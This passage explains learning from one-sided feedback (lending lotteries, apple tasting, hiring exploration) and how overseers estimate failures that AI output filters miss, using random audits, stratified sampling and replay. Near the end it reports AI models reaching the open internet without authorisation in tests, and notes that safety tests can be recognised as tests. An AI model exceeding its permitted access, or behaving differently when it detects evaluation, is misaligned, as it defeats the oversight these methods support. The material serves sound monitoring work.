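1. the facts that the system had at the time
2. the action it took
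3. the probability with which it chose that action
4. the outcome, added later

Agarwal and colleagues built a system at Microsoft that records the first three at the moment of decision, after seeing how easily such records go wrong. Some companies log only a link to a customer's profile. When another program updates the profile, the log no longer shows the information the system used. On Microsoft's news site MSN, editors sometimes overrode the software's choice by locking a story in place. A typical log would then show the editors' story beside the probability of the software's story. A loan officer who vetoed suspicious-looking lottery winners would cause the same problem, because an applicant's real chance would no longer be 5%.

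Delayed feedback can also bias the data. "Clickbait" articles get clicks quickly, so they look better than they are if the system learns from each click as it arrives. Microsoft's system therefore waits a fixed time, ten minutes on MSN, before it uses any outcome.

The third item is surprisingly difficult with language models. Developers usually run one program to write answers quickly and another to train the model. Both programs use the same model, but small differences in arithmetic lead them to assign different probabilities to the same token (a word or piece of a word), as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The differences are small on average, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found tokens for which the gap reached 1.0, meaning that one program assigned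 a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

Sampling settings also affect a token's probability. Some programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. If the discarded tokens had a combined probability of 20%, a token that the model rated at 60% had a 75% chance of being drawn. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend that the program report the probabilities it actually drew from. Weights can correct for the remaining differences during training, but Li and colleagues note that capping the weights brings back part of the bias.

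### Logs that weights cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for a lack of overlap. Suppose the lender leaves the 100 applicants with a past bankruptcy out of its lottery. The formula then counts none of their 35 defaults, and the average estimate falls to (70 + 40) / 1,000 = 11%. A program designing a new lending rule from these figures would treat loans to these applicants as if they never led to a default. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such gaps can drastically mislead a system that learns from the log. For these applicants, a doubly robust estimate depends entirely on its predictions.

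A deterministic system always makes the same choice in a given situation, so it has this problem in every situation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) instead uses the randomness in how users click on a fixed list of results.

Long texts are difficult even when every answer is possible, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the weight for a 500-token answer is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

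Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to compare language models using logged answers to 4,961 prompts. They calculated the probabilities afterwards by running the answers through the models again. One of the models was a copy of the one that had written the logged answers, so under that model every answer's weight should have been 1. The weights instead varied so much that the log was only as informative as an equally weighted log 26% of its size.

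Smoothing the weights raised this measure above 80% for the models tested, but the estimates still picked the better of two models only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Few of the logged answers resembled what the other models would usually write. When Landesberg and Narayan instead drew new answers from each model and scored them with an automated judge, calibrated against a small set of more expensive judgements, they ranked the models correctly 94% of the time. Adding the logged answers through a doubly robust estimator did not improve the results. Developers can often draw new answers cheaply, but they can't do so when the result depends on what a real customer did next.

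### What discarding failures costs

Companies that deploy a language model often learn only whether its choice was right. They commonly train the model further on its successes and discard its failures. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) measured what is lost by discarding the failures.

Yuan used a small language model that sorts messages into categories. In one test it chose among ten topics for a message to a bank, and in another among six emotions. The model usually chose according to its probabilities, but 10% of the time it picked an option completely at random. The log recorded the message, the choice, the probability of that choice and whether it was right. Yuan then trained the model on 5,000 logged choices.

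| What the model learned from | Accuracy on bank messages | Accuracy on emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 61.5% |
| Successes and failures | 93.1% | 82.7% |
| The correct answer to every message | 94.6% | 87.1% |

Discarding failures lowered the score by 2.6 points on bank messages and by about 21 on emotions, where the model had been wrong more often than right. Successes come mostly from messages the model could already handle. A failure rules out only one option, so it reveals less than a success, but it corrects a mistake. The model trained only on successes was also too confident. When it gave an answer at least 95% probability, it was wrong about 6% of the time on bank messages, compared with 1.4% for the model that had also learned from failures.

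Much of this information came from the random choices. On bank messages, 58% of the failures involved an option other than the model's top choice, and the log would have contained none of these if the model had always picked its top choice.

Weighting the records by their probabilities made no difference to the accuracy of Yuan's model. This doesn't contradict the lending example, where the lender wants an average over all applicants, so it matters how many of each kind it sees. Yuan's model was learning whether a given option is right for a given message, which doesn't depend on how often that option appears in the log. Weights are unnecessary for this purpose if every option has some chance of being tried and the model is flexible enough to learn the pattern. Yuan simulated the feedback from data sets with known answers and did not test doubly robust training.

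### Instructions that an agent never saw

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, often load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. The file might tell the agent to run the tests after each edit. People and automated tools read transcripts of past sessions to decide what to add to these files. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) analyses what such transcripts can reveal.

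A transcript shows whether the agent followed an instruction in the file, and may show whether following it did harm. If an instruction is missing from the file, a reviewer will notice only if something goes wrong and they realise that the instruction would have prevented it. Counting these incidents shows how often reviewers notice a missing instruction, but not how much it would have helped.

Even for instructions in the file, deleting the ones that the agent ignores is risky. Suppose an agent runs the tests in only 40% of the sessions where it should, but running them prevents serious bugs. It follows a rule about comment style 95% of the time, with almost no benefit. Someone who deletes the most ignored instruction will remove the useful one. Liu and colleagues prove that records of compliance alone cannot prevent this mistake, however many sessions they cover, because the records would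 look the same if the values of the two instructions were swapped.

They try the candidate instructions in batches, measure how much each one helps when the agent follows it, and keep the best set. To predict how untested combinations would perform, they must assume a particular relationship between how much attention an instruction demands and how readily the agent follows it. This assumption matters because instructions compete for the agent's attention. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91% of the relevant instructions in a file of 40, but only 5% of the same instructions when the file contained 3,200. A random trial of one instruction therefore measures its value alongside the others loaded at the time, and that value may change as the file grows.

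## How much must a system explore, and who bears the cost?

Accepting some applicants at random gives a lender unbiased estimates, but some of those applicants default. So the lender wants to explore only as much as it must to discover which of its refusals are wrong. Computer scientists have worked out how much exploration this takes in a simplified game, where an opponent picks the cases and the learner tries to make few mistakes.

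### The apple-tasting game

David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long analysed apple tasting in a paper published in 2000, and Raman and colleagues restate and extend their results. In each of the game's T rounds, the opponent presents a case, and the learner sees the answer only if it accepts. Each wrong decision counts as one mistake. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, including one that is right about every case.

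*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that accepting a case shows how both accepting and refusing it would have turned out. A lender that sees a borrower default, for example, also knows that refusing the loan would have been right. Each random acceptance therefore gives full feedback on that case and causes at most one mistake.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long used this to adapt methods that normally need full feedback. They start with a method that would make at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong refusals with full feedback, and change its rule only when feedback reveals a mistake. Whenever the rule calls for a refusal, the adapted method accepts anyway with probability p.

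- **Wrong refusals.** The learner makes fewer than 1/p of these, on average, before it happens to accept such a case and discovers its error. It has at most M₋ errors of this kind to discover, so the total is at most M₋/p.
- **Random acceptances of bad cases.** There are at most pT of these on average.

The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most M₊ + M₋/p + pT. The best choice is p = √(M₋/T), which gives

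M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

Suppose a lender faces unlimited kinds of applicants, only one of which would repay. With full feedback, it could refuse everyone until its first mistake showed it which kind to accept. In total, it would make no wrong acceptances (M₊ = 0) and at most one wrong refusal (M₋ = 1). With one-sided feedback and 10,000 decisions, it should accept 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and it will make at most 200 mistakes on average. With a million decisions, it should accept 0.1%, and it will make at most 2,000 mistakes on average. This limit is higher, but it falls from 2% to 0.2% as a share of decisions.

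No method can do much better. The opponent can divide the 10,000 decisions into 100 blocks, each containing 100 applicants of a new kind. If the learner is likely to accept at least one applicant in every block, the opponent can make all the applicants bad, and the learner then averages at least half a mistake per block, or 50 in total. If the learner will probably refuse everyone in some block, the opponent can make that kind of applicant good. The learner then has a better than even chance of making 100 mistakes, so it averages at least 50. The general lower bound is ½ × min(½√(T × M₋), M₊). It applies when the opponent can force any learner with full feedback to make either M₊ wrong acceptances or M₋ wrong refusals.

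### The Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension, L, is the number of mistakes an opponent can force when the learner chooses without randomness and sees every answer. Suppose applicants have a credit score of 1, 2 or 3, and the right rule accepts everyone at or above some cut-off. The four candidate rules are to accept everyone, accept scores of 2 and 3, accept only 3, or accept nobody.

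The opponent starts with an applicant who scores 2 and makes the lender's decision wrong, whatever it is. This leaves two candidates. If the applicant was good, the opponent next presents someone who scores 1. If the applicant was bad, it presents someone who scores 3. It makes this decision wrong too, which leaves one candidate. The opponent has forced two mistakes and can't force a third, so L = 2. With seven possible scores, there are eight candidates and L = 3. If scores can take any value on a continuous scale, the opponent can keep splitting the list of candidates forever, so L is infinite.

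L alone determines how many mistakes the best such learner must make with full feedback, but not with one-sided feedback. For example, L is 1 both when exactly one kind of applicant is good and when exactly one kind is bad. In the second case, the lender can accept everybody until the first default, which identifies the bad kind. The lender can learn with few mistakes when the right rule refuses few people, but makes many when it has to search for rare good cases among applicants it would otherwise refuse.

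### Three rates of growth

Raman and colleagues proved that, for any list of rules, the number of mistakes under one-sided feedback grows in one of three ways.

| Mistakes in T decisions | When this happens | What an overseer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below a fixed number | There is a limit to how many cases can turn out bad although each might have been good | The system can eventually stop exploring |
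| Grow like √T | There is no such limit, but L is finite | The system must keep exploring, at a falling rate |
| Grow like T | L is infinite | The share of wrong decisions may never fall, unless the overseer narrows the list of rules or can assume something about which cases arrive |

In the first situation, the learner can accept every case that might still be good. It then never refuses a good case, and its wrong acceptances stay within the limit in the table. Any finite list of rules falls into this situation because each wrong acceptance eliminates at least one rule. But the limit can be very large. If only one of a million kinds of applicants is good, this strategy could make 999,999 mistakes, so a lender with 10,000 decisions to make should use random acceptance instead.

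People with identical records behave differently, so in practice no rule is right about everyone, and the fair comparison is with the best rule on the list. Raman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a learner must make at least √(LT/8) more mistakes than that rule, but need not make more than 3√(LT ln T) extra mistakes. The lower bound holds even for a learner that sees every answer, so when outcomes are noisy, hiding the results of refusals has little effect on how fast the extra mistakes accumulate.

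The method gives more weight to rules that have done well. It accepts each case with a probability based on a weighted vote of the rules, and that probability never falls below a minimum. For 100 rules and 10,000 decisions, the formula sets the minimum at about 1.5%, and the method is guaranteed to make, on average, at most about 640 more mistakes than the best rule. The guarantee is loose, but it holds for any sequence of cases.

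### Exploring without a lottery

Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner does not need randomness whenever L is finite. A deterministic learner can keep its mistakes to at most a constant times √(L × T × log T), and for some lists of rules no deterministic learner can improve on that rate.

In the example with one good kind of applicant, the lender could refuse each kind 100 times and then accept the next applicant of that kind. Each wrong acceptance comes after 100 refusals of the same kind, so the lender makes at most 100 wrong acceptances in 10,000 decisions, and it turns away the good kind at most 100 times. In the general method, the learner keeps a tally for each surviving rule of the cases it refused that the rule marked for acceptance. A rule's weight doubles each time its tally rises by a set amount. The learner accepts a case once the combined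 weight of the rules that mark it for acceptance is at least the original number of rules.

A deterministic learner gives an overseer a limit on mistakes that always holds, whereas a randomised learner's limit holds only on average. The overseer can also simulate the deterministic learner's decisions in advance, and there are no random numbers for anyone to predict and exploit. However, a deterministic learner handles noise less well. If the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, a randomised learner makes about 2,000 and a deterministic one about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The deterministic learner's records also contain no acceptance probabilities between 0 and 1, so the overseer can't reweight them to get an unbiased estimate.

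### Learners that may abstain

Some systems can abstain from answering. A program that reads medical scans might answer "healthy", "ill" or "ask a doctor", and its developers might learn the truth only when it gives one of the first two answers. Yu and Blanchard (2026) study a learner in this position in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. Ordinary cases arrive at random from a fixed population, but an opponent can insert any number of strange ones. Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstaining counts as an error only on ordinary cases. The learner never finds out which cases were ordinary.

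The opponent's power now depends on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can classify in every possible combination. For cut-offs on a continuous score, d is 1, because no cut-off accepts the lower of two scores and refuses the higher. L is infinite for the same rules, so a learner that must always accept or refuse can keep making mistakes at a constant rate, but one that can abstain does much better.

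When abstaining hides the answer, Yu and Blanchard's method keeps mistakes and needless abstentions each to roughly T^(3/4) over T cases. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced this to about √(dT) and proved that no learner can beat that rate, even one that sees every answer. For a million cases and d = 1, this lowers each kind of error from about 32,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hiding the answers increases the errors by at most a constant factor and adds a comparatively small number of abstentions. Developers can also trade one kind of error for the other, for example by accepting about 32,000 needless abstentions to reduce mistakes to about 32.

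Blanchard and colleagues' learner stores every case without its answer. If it stored the answers it received and learned from those, the proof would fail, because the learner chooses which cases get answers. Instead, it uses answers only after a mistake, to eliminate rules, and it periodically restores the full list of rules and starts again. For each new case, it calculates how much uncertainty about the stored cases would remain if the answer were "healthy", and how much if it were "ill". It abstains if both amounts are more than three-quarters of the current uncertainty. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes at least a quarter of the current uncertainty.

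The guarantee assumes that one candidate rule is always right and that the opponent chose the inserted cases in advance. Blanchard and colleagues have a similar guarantee against an opponent that reacts to the learner, but only for some families of rules, including linear ones.

### Accepting when the optimistic estimate clears the bar

The methods so far protect against the worst possible sequence of cases. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, propose a more practical method for a lender that can predict repayment with a formula. It explores where the lender is most uncertain:

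1. Accept an initial batch of applicants and record what happens.
2. Fit the formula to everyone accepted so far.
3. For each new applicant, calculate the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is √(xᵀA⁻¹x), where x lists the applicant's recorded facts and A summarises the facts of everyone accepted so far. It is large for applicants unlike those the lender has accepted.
4. Accept if the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty exceeds the bar.
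5. Add the new outcomes and return to the second step.

If the lender knows only which group an applicant belongs to, the uncertainty is 1/√n after n loans to that group. Suppose the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment and adds 0.5 times the uncertainty to its best guess. A group with 400 loans and a 66% repayment rate gets an optimistic estimate of 66% + 2.5%, or 68.5%, so the lender refuses. A group with nine loans and a best guess of 60% gets 76.7%, so the lender accepts. If the second group's rate stays at 60%, lending to it stops after 25 loans in total. A creditworthy group that starts with two defaults in five loans would still get loans, because its optimistic estimate is 82%.

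Jiang and colleagues measure the size of a mistake by how far the applicant's expected outcome is from the bar, so mistakes about borderline applicants count for little. They prove that their method's total error grows like √T. The total grows faster, like T^(2/3), for a lender that accepts everyone for a while and then fixes its rule permanently. In their proof, the multiple of the uncertainty rises slowly over time, which makes it unlikely that early bad luck will shut out a good group.

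They compared methods on ten public data sets, revealing outcomes only for accepted cases. On 1,000 German credit records, with the bar set so that half the applicants fell below it and a logistic model making the predictions, the total costs were:

| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Greedy: accept if the prediction exceeds the bar | 35.7 |
| Greedy, with occasional random decisions in either direction | 35.2 |
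| Greedy, with occasional random acceptances | 33.6 |
| The same bonus for every applicant, shrinking over time | 23.2 |
| A bonus based on uncertainty | 20.3 |

The uncertainty bonus usually did best across the data sets, but on records from a bank's marketing campaign it did no better than the greedy method. Jiang and colleagues also chose the best setting for each method after seeing the results, which a real lender can't do. They mention an earlier study of spam filtering by D. Sculley, which found that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's random acceptances worked worse than a simple greedy strategy.

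### How patience and group size affect exploration

A small example shows why Wei's best lending policy is lenient at first and gets stricter as outcomes accumulate. Suppose the lender earns $30 on a repaid loan and loses $70 on a default, so it breaks even at a 70% repayment rate. A group has repaid two of three loans, and the lender uses that record as its estimate of the group's repayment rate. The next loan will lose $3.33 on average. But if the borrower repays, the record improves to three of four, and later loans to the group should earn $5 each on average.

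If the lender values each future loan 1% less than the one before, those later loans are worth about $495 today. There is a two-in-three chance of getting them, so the information is worth at least $330, far more than it costs. If the group had repaid 2,000 loans out of 3,000, the estimate would be the same, but the lender should stop because one more repayment would hardly change that estimate.

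The result also depends on how many members of the group will apply in future. If only one applicant in 100 belongs to the group, and the lender still discounts by 1% per applicant, the information is worth only about $2.30 by Wei's formula, so the lender should refuse the group immediately and permanently. A profit-seeking lender therefore has less reason to explore small groups, even if their members are just as creditworthy.

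Real lenders have more than one kind of applicant. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) proves that with a limited number of kinds, the best policy is to run a separate rule of this type for each. When there are too many kinds for that, the method trains a classifier on repeated random resamples of the data to measure how uncertain its predictions are. In experiments with a limited number of kinds, the policy needed no tuning and consistently earned more than the alternatives.

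### Exploration in résumé screening

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested an optimistic rule on applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. It compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. The first algorithm picked applicants with the highest predicted chance of receiving and accepting a job offer. The second used the most optimistic estimate of that chance, so when two applicants had the same prediction, it picked the one whose prediction was less certain.

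| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms improved greatly on the recruiters' hiring rate. The exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the one that didn't explore, but it selected almost six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm's data, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

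This was a simulation on past applications, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to people the company never interviewed. The hiring rates in the table come from reweighting the interviewed applicants, which assumes that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. The assumption is plausible here because recruiters had little more than the résumés and had not met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and the applicants strict screeners selected did no better than those lenient screeners selected. If screeners had noticed something useful outside the data, the strict screeners' choices should have done better.

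A job offer still reflects the company's judgement, and if its interviewers were biased, the algorithms would learn that bias. Performance ratings and promotions, available for a few of the people hired, suggested that the algorithms' preferences were at least as good as the recruiters'. Hiring is also an easy place to explore, because an interview that goes badly wastes a few hours, whereas a bad loan can leave someone in debt.

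### Who bears the risk

Suppose the lender makes loans to 20 randomly chosen applicants with a past bankruptcy, a group in which 35% would default. About 7 will default and 13 will repay. On the terms above, the lender loses $100 in total. The 7 who default may lose more, since they are left with debts they can't pay and damaged credit records. At the Spanish lender that Kozodoi and colleagues studied, most of the randomly approved borrowers fell behind on their payments. When a judge releases defendants at random, the risk also falls on strangers who may become victims of crime.

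Never exploring harms people too. Of the 100 applicants with a past bankruptcy, 65 would have repaid, and each of them loses whatever the loan would have made possible. Nobody can tell which 65 they are, so Wei describes the cost of a refusal as "unknowable". When a released defendant commits a crime, newspapers can name the victim and the judge may have to answer for it, but jailing a defendant who would have behaved well leaves no comparable evidence. Officials who react mainly to the harm they can see will therefore explore too little.

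That does not settle whether it is right to put one person at risk to learn about others. The objection to doing so is strongest for bail, because a crime victim did not agree to the experiment and may gain nothing from the results. It is weaker for lending, where the borrower asked for the money and the lender chose to take the risk. But a borrower who doesn't know that the lender expects them to default has not fully consented, so the lender should disclose this when it offers the loan.

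A lottery can also seem unfair because it treats identical applicants differently, but a fixed cut-off already separates people whose scores differ by a single point. If refusal is permanent, nobody in the refused group ever gets the chance to show that they would repay a loan.

The lender has its own reasons to explore too little, because it pays for the bad loans while much of the benefit goes to applicants it would otherwise have wrongly refused and to competitors who copy its new rule. A regulator that cares about those applicants might reasonably require more exploration than the lender would choose, or help pay for it, especially for small groups.

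The lender can reduce the harm by exploring mostly near the cut-off. Lending to an applicant with a 69% chance of repaying loses $1 on average, while lending to one with a 40% chance loses $30. If people just below the cut-off do well, the lender can lower it and try the next group down. But this may never reach a group the lender has badly misjudged. The bankrupt applicants' estimated chance of repaying might stay far below the cut-off, whatever their true risk. The lender can address this by giving everyone further below the cut-off a very small chance of a loan, though this makes its estimate noisier.

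The lender can also cap its losses by fixing the number of random loans in advance. If it instead stops at the tenth default, the share of loans that defaulted will tend to overstate the true rate, because an early run of defaults ends the lottery sooner. Smaller loans limit the loss from each default, but some people who would repay $200 would not repay $5,000, so the results may not apply to loans of ordinary size.

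A third safeguard is to let the lottery turn refusals into acceptances but never the reverse, so nobody loses a loan or stays in jail because of a random draw. When feedback is one-sided, this loses no information about outcomes, because how a refused person would have behaved is never observed. In the German credit test, random acceptances also cost less than randomising in both directions.

Leniency does not protect third parties. A court could limit the lottery to people facing minor charges, but then it would learn nothing from the lottery about defendants accused of violent crimes. For those defendants, it would have to compare lenient and strict judges, which requires no extra releases.

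## How can an overseer measure failures that nothing flagged?

Many companies run a filter over their AI systems' outputs and ask people to review the ones it flags. The reviews show how many flags were false alarms, but not how many failures the filter missed, because nobody reads the outputs it passed. In the notation used for lending, D = 1 now marks a flagged output, which a reviewer sees, and Y = 1 marks a real failure.

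Exam boards have the same problem when software flags possible cheats and experts review only those cases. Fauss, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors*, note that the share of cheats the software misses "cannot be evaluated empirically". Their system relies on a statistical model that assumes the recorded behaviour of cheats and of honest test takers follows distributions of known types. An overseer who also reviews some unflagged cases at random doesn't need that assumption to estimate the share missed.

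### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 4,000 of them are real failures. These figures would be the same whether the filter missed no failures or 100,000. The overseer therefore picks 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged outputs at random, and reviewers find no failures among them.

Some failures may still remain in the other 987,000. If a share p of the unflagged outputs are failures, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so

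upper limit = 3 / n

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean reviews put the upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged actions at 0.1%, or 990 missed failures. The filter may therefore have caught as little as 80% of all failures (4,000 of 4,990).

| Random unflagged outputs reviewed, with no failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate | Most failures the filter could have missed | Least share of failures it caught |
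|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 80% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 98% |

If reviewers find one failure among the 3,000, the best estimate is 330 missed failures. The upper limit rises to about 1,560, so the filter may have caught as few as 72% of all failures.

These limits hold however the filter works, but they assume that reviewers recognise a failure when they read one. If reviewers overlook half of all failures, the filter could have missed 1,980 instead of 990. The 80% figure would still hold if they also overlooked half the failures among the flagged outputs, since both totals would double. But failures that get past a filter are probably subtler than those it catches, and a reviewer who knows that an output wasn't flagged may read it less carefully. The overseer can reduce the second problem by mixing unflagged outputs into the reviewers' usual queue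 without marking them.

### Sampling more where failures are likely

In stratified sampling, an analyst divides cases into groups, called strata, and reviews a random sample from each. The analyst then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of all cases. This is inverse-probability weighting with one probability per group, so the estimate is unbiased even if some groups get far more reviews than others.

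YouTube uses this method to estimate its violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. It counts views because a slow removal may do little harm if few people watch the video. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stayed up for over a day but got only 100 views with one that reached thousands of people within hours.

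*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned, explains the procedure. A classifier scores videos by how likely they are to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four score ranges, plus a group for unscored videos, and reviewers judge the videos in the sample. Barnett works through a hypothetical day on which 0.2% of views break the rules and reviewers check 4,000 views. The last column here is calculated from the others.

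| Group | Share of views | Views that break the rules | Views sampled | Expected violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

Each group's sample is proportional to its share of views multiplied by √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's violation rate. This allocation minimizes the error for a given number of reviews. The typical error is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of 4,000 views from the whole site. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to match it. Barnett found that nine groups would reduce the error only to 0.052.

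An inaccurate classifier would waste reviews but would not bias the result, because people judge the sampled videos and every view has a known chance of selection. YouTube also recalculates the sample sizes daily from the violation rates of the previous 90 days, so it shifts reviews towards any group where violations are increasing.

The lowest-risk group is still hard to measure. It contains a fifth of all the violations in Barnett's example, but a day's sample would include only about one of them, and none on roughly a third of days. YouTube therefore publishes quarterly averages. In early 2021 its estimate was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

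Stratifying can also raise the upper limit on missed failures when reviewers find none in the sample. Suppose the overseer in the filter example assigns half of the 3,000 reviews to the 90,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores and half to the other 900,000. Each review in the larger group then represents 600 outputs instead of 330, so if reviewers find no failures, the upper limit rises from 990 missed failures to 1,800. An overseer who worries that the scores may be badly wrong should keep most of the reviews in the low-scoring group.

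According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, the violative view rate, excluding spam, fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. The rate depends on the rules as well as the videos, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025. It also depends on how accurately reviewers judge the videos, which Barnett did not assess.

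### Audits that catch and count at the same time

Tax authorities want to catch people who underpay and to know how much tax goes unpaid in total. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits because a return looks suspicious, and runs a separate programme of random audits to estimate the total. The random audits are expensive, since many find little unpaid tax.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the same audits to find unpaid tax and to estimate its total. The method groups tax returns by predicted underpayment, audits the high groups more heavily, and chooses at random within each group. For example, an authority that can audit 1,000 of 100,000 returns might audit 700 of the 5,000 most suspicious and 300 of the other 95,000. In the estimate, each audited return then counts for about 7 returns in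 the first group and about 317 in the second. In tests on IRS data, the method found about as much unpaid tax as the alternatives while keeping the estimate of the total unbiased.

An AI developer could organise its reviews in the same way, giving suspicious outputs a high chance of review and everything else a small one. Reviewers would then see fewer of the most suspicious outputs than if they reviewed outputs in order of suspicion.

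### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A language model can label far more outputs than people can, but its mistakes bias the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed how to correct this with a small random set of human labels, in a method they called prediction-powered inference. For N outputs with machine labels f, of which a random n also have human labels Y, the estimated failure rate is

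estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

The first sum is the failure rate based on the machine's judgments. The second is the machine's average error on the outputs that people also checked. This is the doubly robust formula from the lottery example, with the same chance of human review for every output.

Suppose a model checks 100,000 answers and marks 12% as containing a factual error. People check 1,000 of the 100,000 answers at random and find errors in 95, while the model marked 115 of the same 1,000. The model missed 10 real errors and raised 30 false alarms. The correction is (95 − 115) / 1,000, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 10%. Its standard error is about 0.64 points, compared with 0.93 for the human labels alone. Adding the machine labels therefore improves precision about as much as adding another 1,100 human labels would.

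The gain disappears when the overseer wants to rule out rare failures that the machine can't recognise. If people check 3,000 outputs and never disagree with the machine, then by the rule of three it could still be missing failures in up to 0.1% of outputs. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because the correction's estimated error is zero when the sample contains no disagreements.

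### How AI developers sample real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most safety tests can't predict how often a new model will misbehave once people use it, because the tests cover too few situations, don't represent ordinary use and are easy to recognise as tests. OpenAI now also has the new model respond to earlier conversations and examines its replies. A post of the same title reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, this method was right 92% of the time about whether a type of failure would become more or less common, among types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

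OpenAI also tested whether public conversations could stand in for private ones. It took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write a new final reply to each. Another model graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. The researchers compared the results with failure rates in real use, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. Any failure the grading model doesn't recognise goes uncounted, so human labels on a random subset would be a useful check.

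Sample size limits what replay can detect. OpenAI warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a random sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no example.

Developers also search their records for specific kinds of failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic looked for misuse after discovering that the filters had been off. Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

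All 92 of those transcripts had been flagged, so reading them could not show what Claude Sonnet 5 had missed. A modest random sample of unflagged chats would not have ruled out a large number of misses either. If staff had read 3,000 and found no harmful ones, the upper limit on the number missed would still have been about 133,000.

The rarer a failure is, the more an overseer has to rely on a targeted search to find it. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. One of these incidents happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. If each incident involved a single transcript, a random sample of 100,000 transcripts would have had less than a 1-in-1,000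 chance of including any of them. But even a targeted search gives only a minimum count, because it can miss incidents.

### Making rare failures common, then reweighting

Training on sampled answers seldom corrects very rare behaviour, and a developer may need to know its rate before millions of people use the model. One approach is to draw dangerous cases on purpose and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling, and it uses the same kind of weights as the help desk's log. If p(x) is the chance of prompt x in ordinary use and q(x) is the chance the tester gives it, then

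estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × Yᵢ

Suppose one prompt in a million concerns a particular subject, and the model fails on 30% of those prompts and no others. Its failure rate is 3 in 10 million, so a million random prompts would probably include no failures. A tester who draws half of the prompts from that subject will see about 150 failures in 1,000 prompts. The tester then weights each failure by the subject's normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.000001 / 0.5, or 2 in a million. The estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.000002 / 1,000, which is 3 in 10 million.

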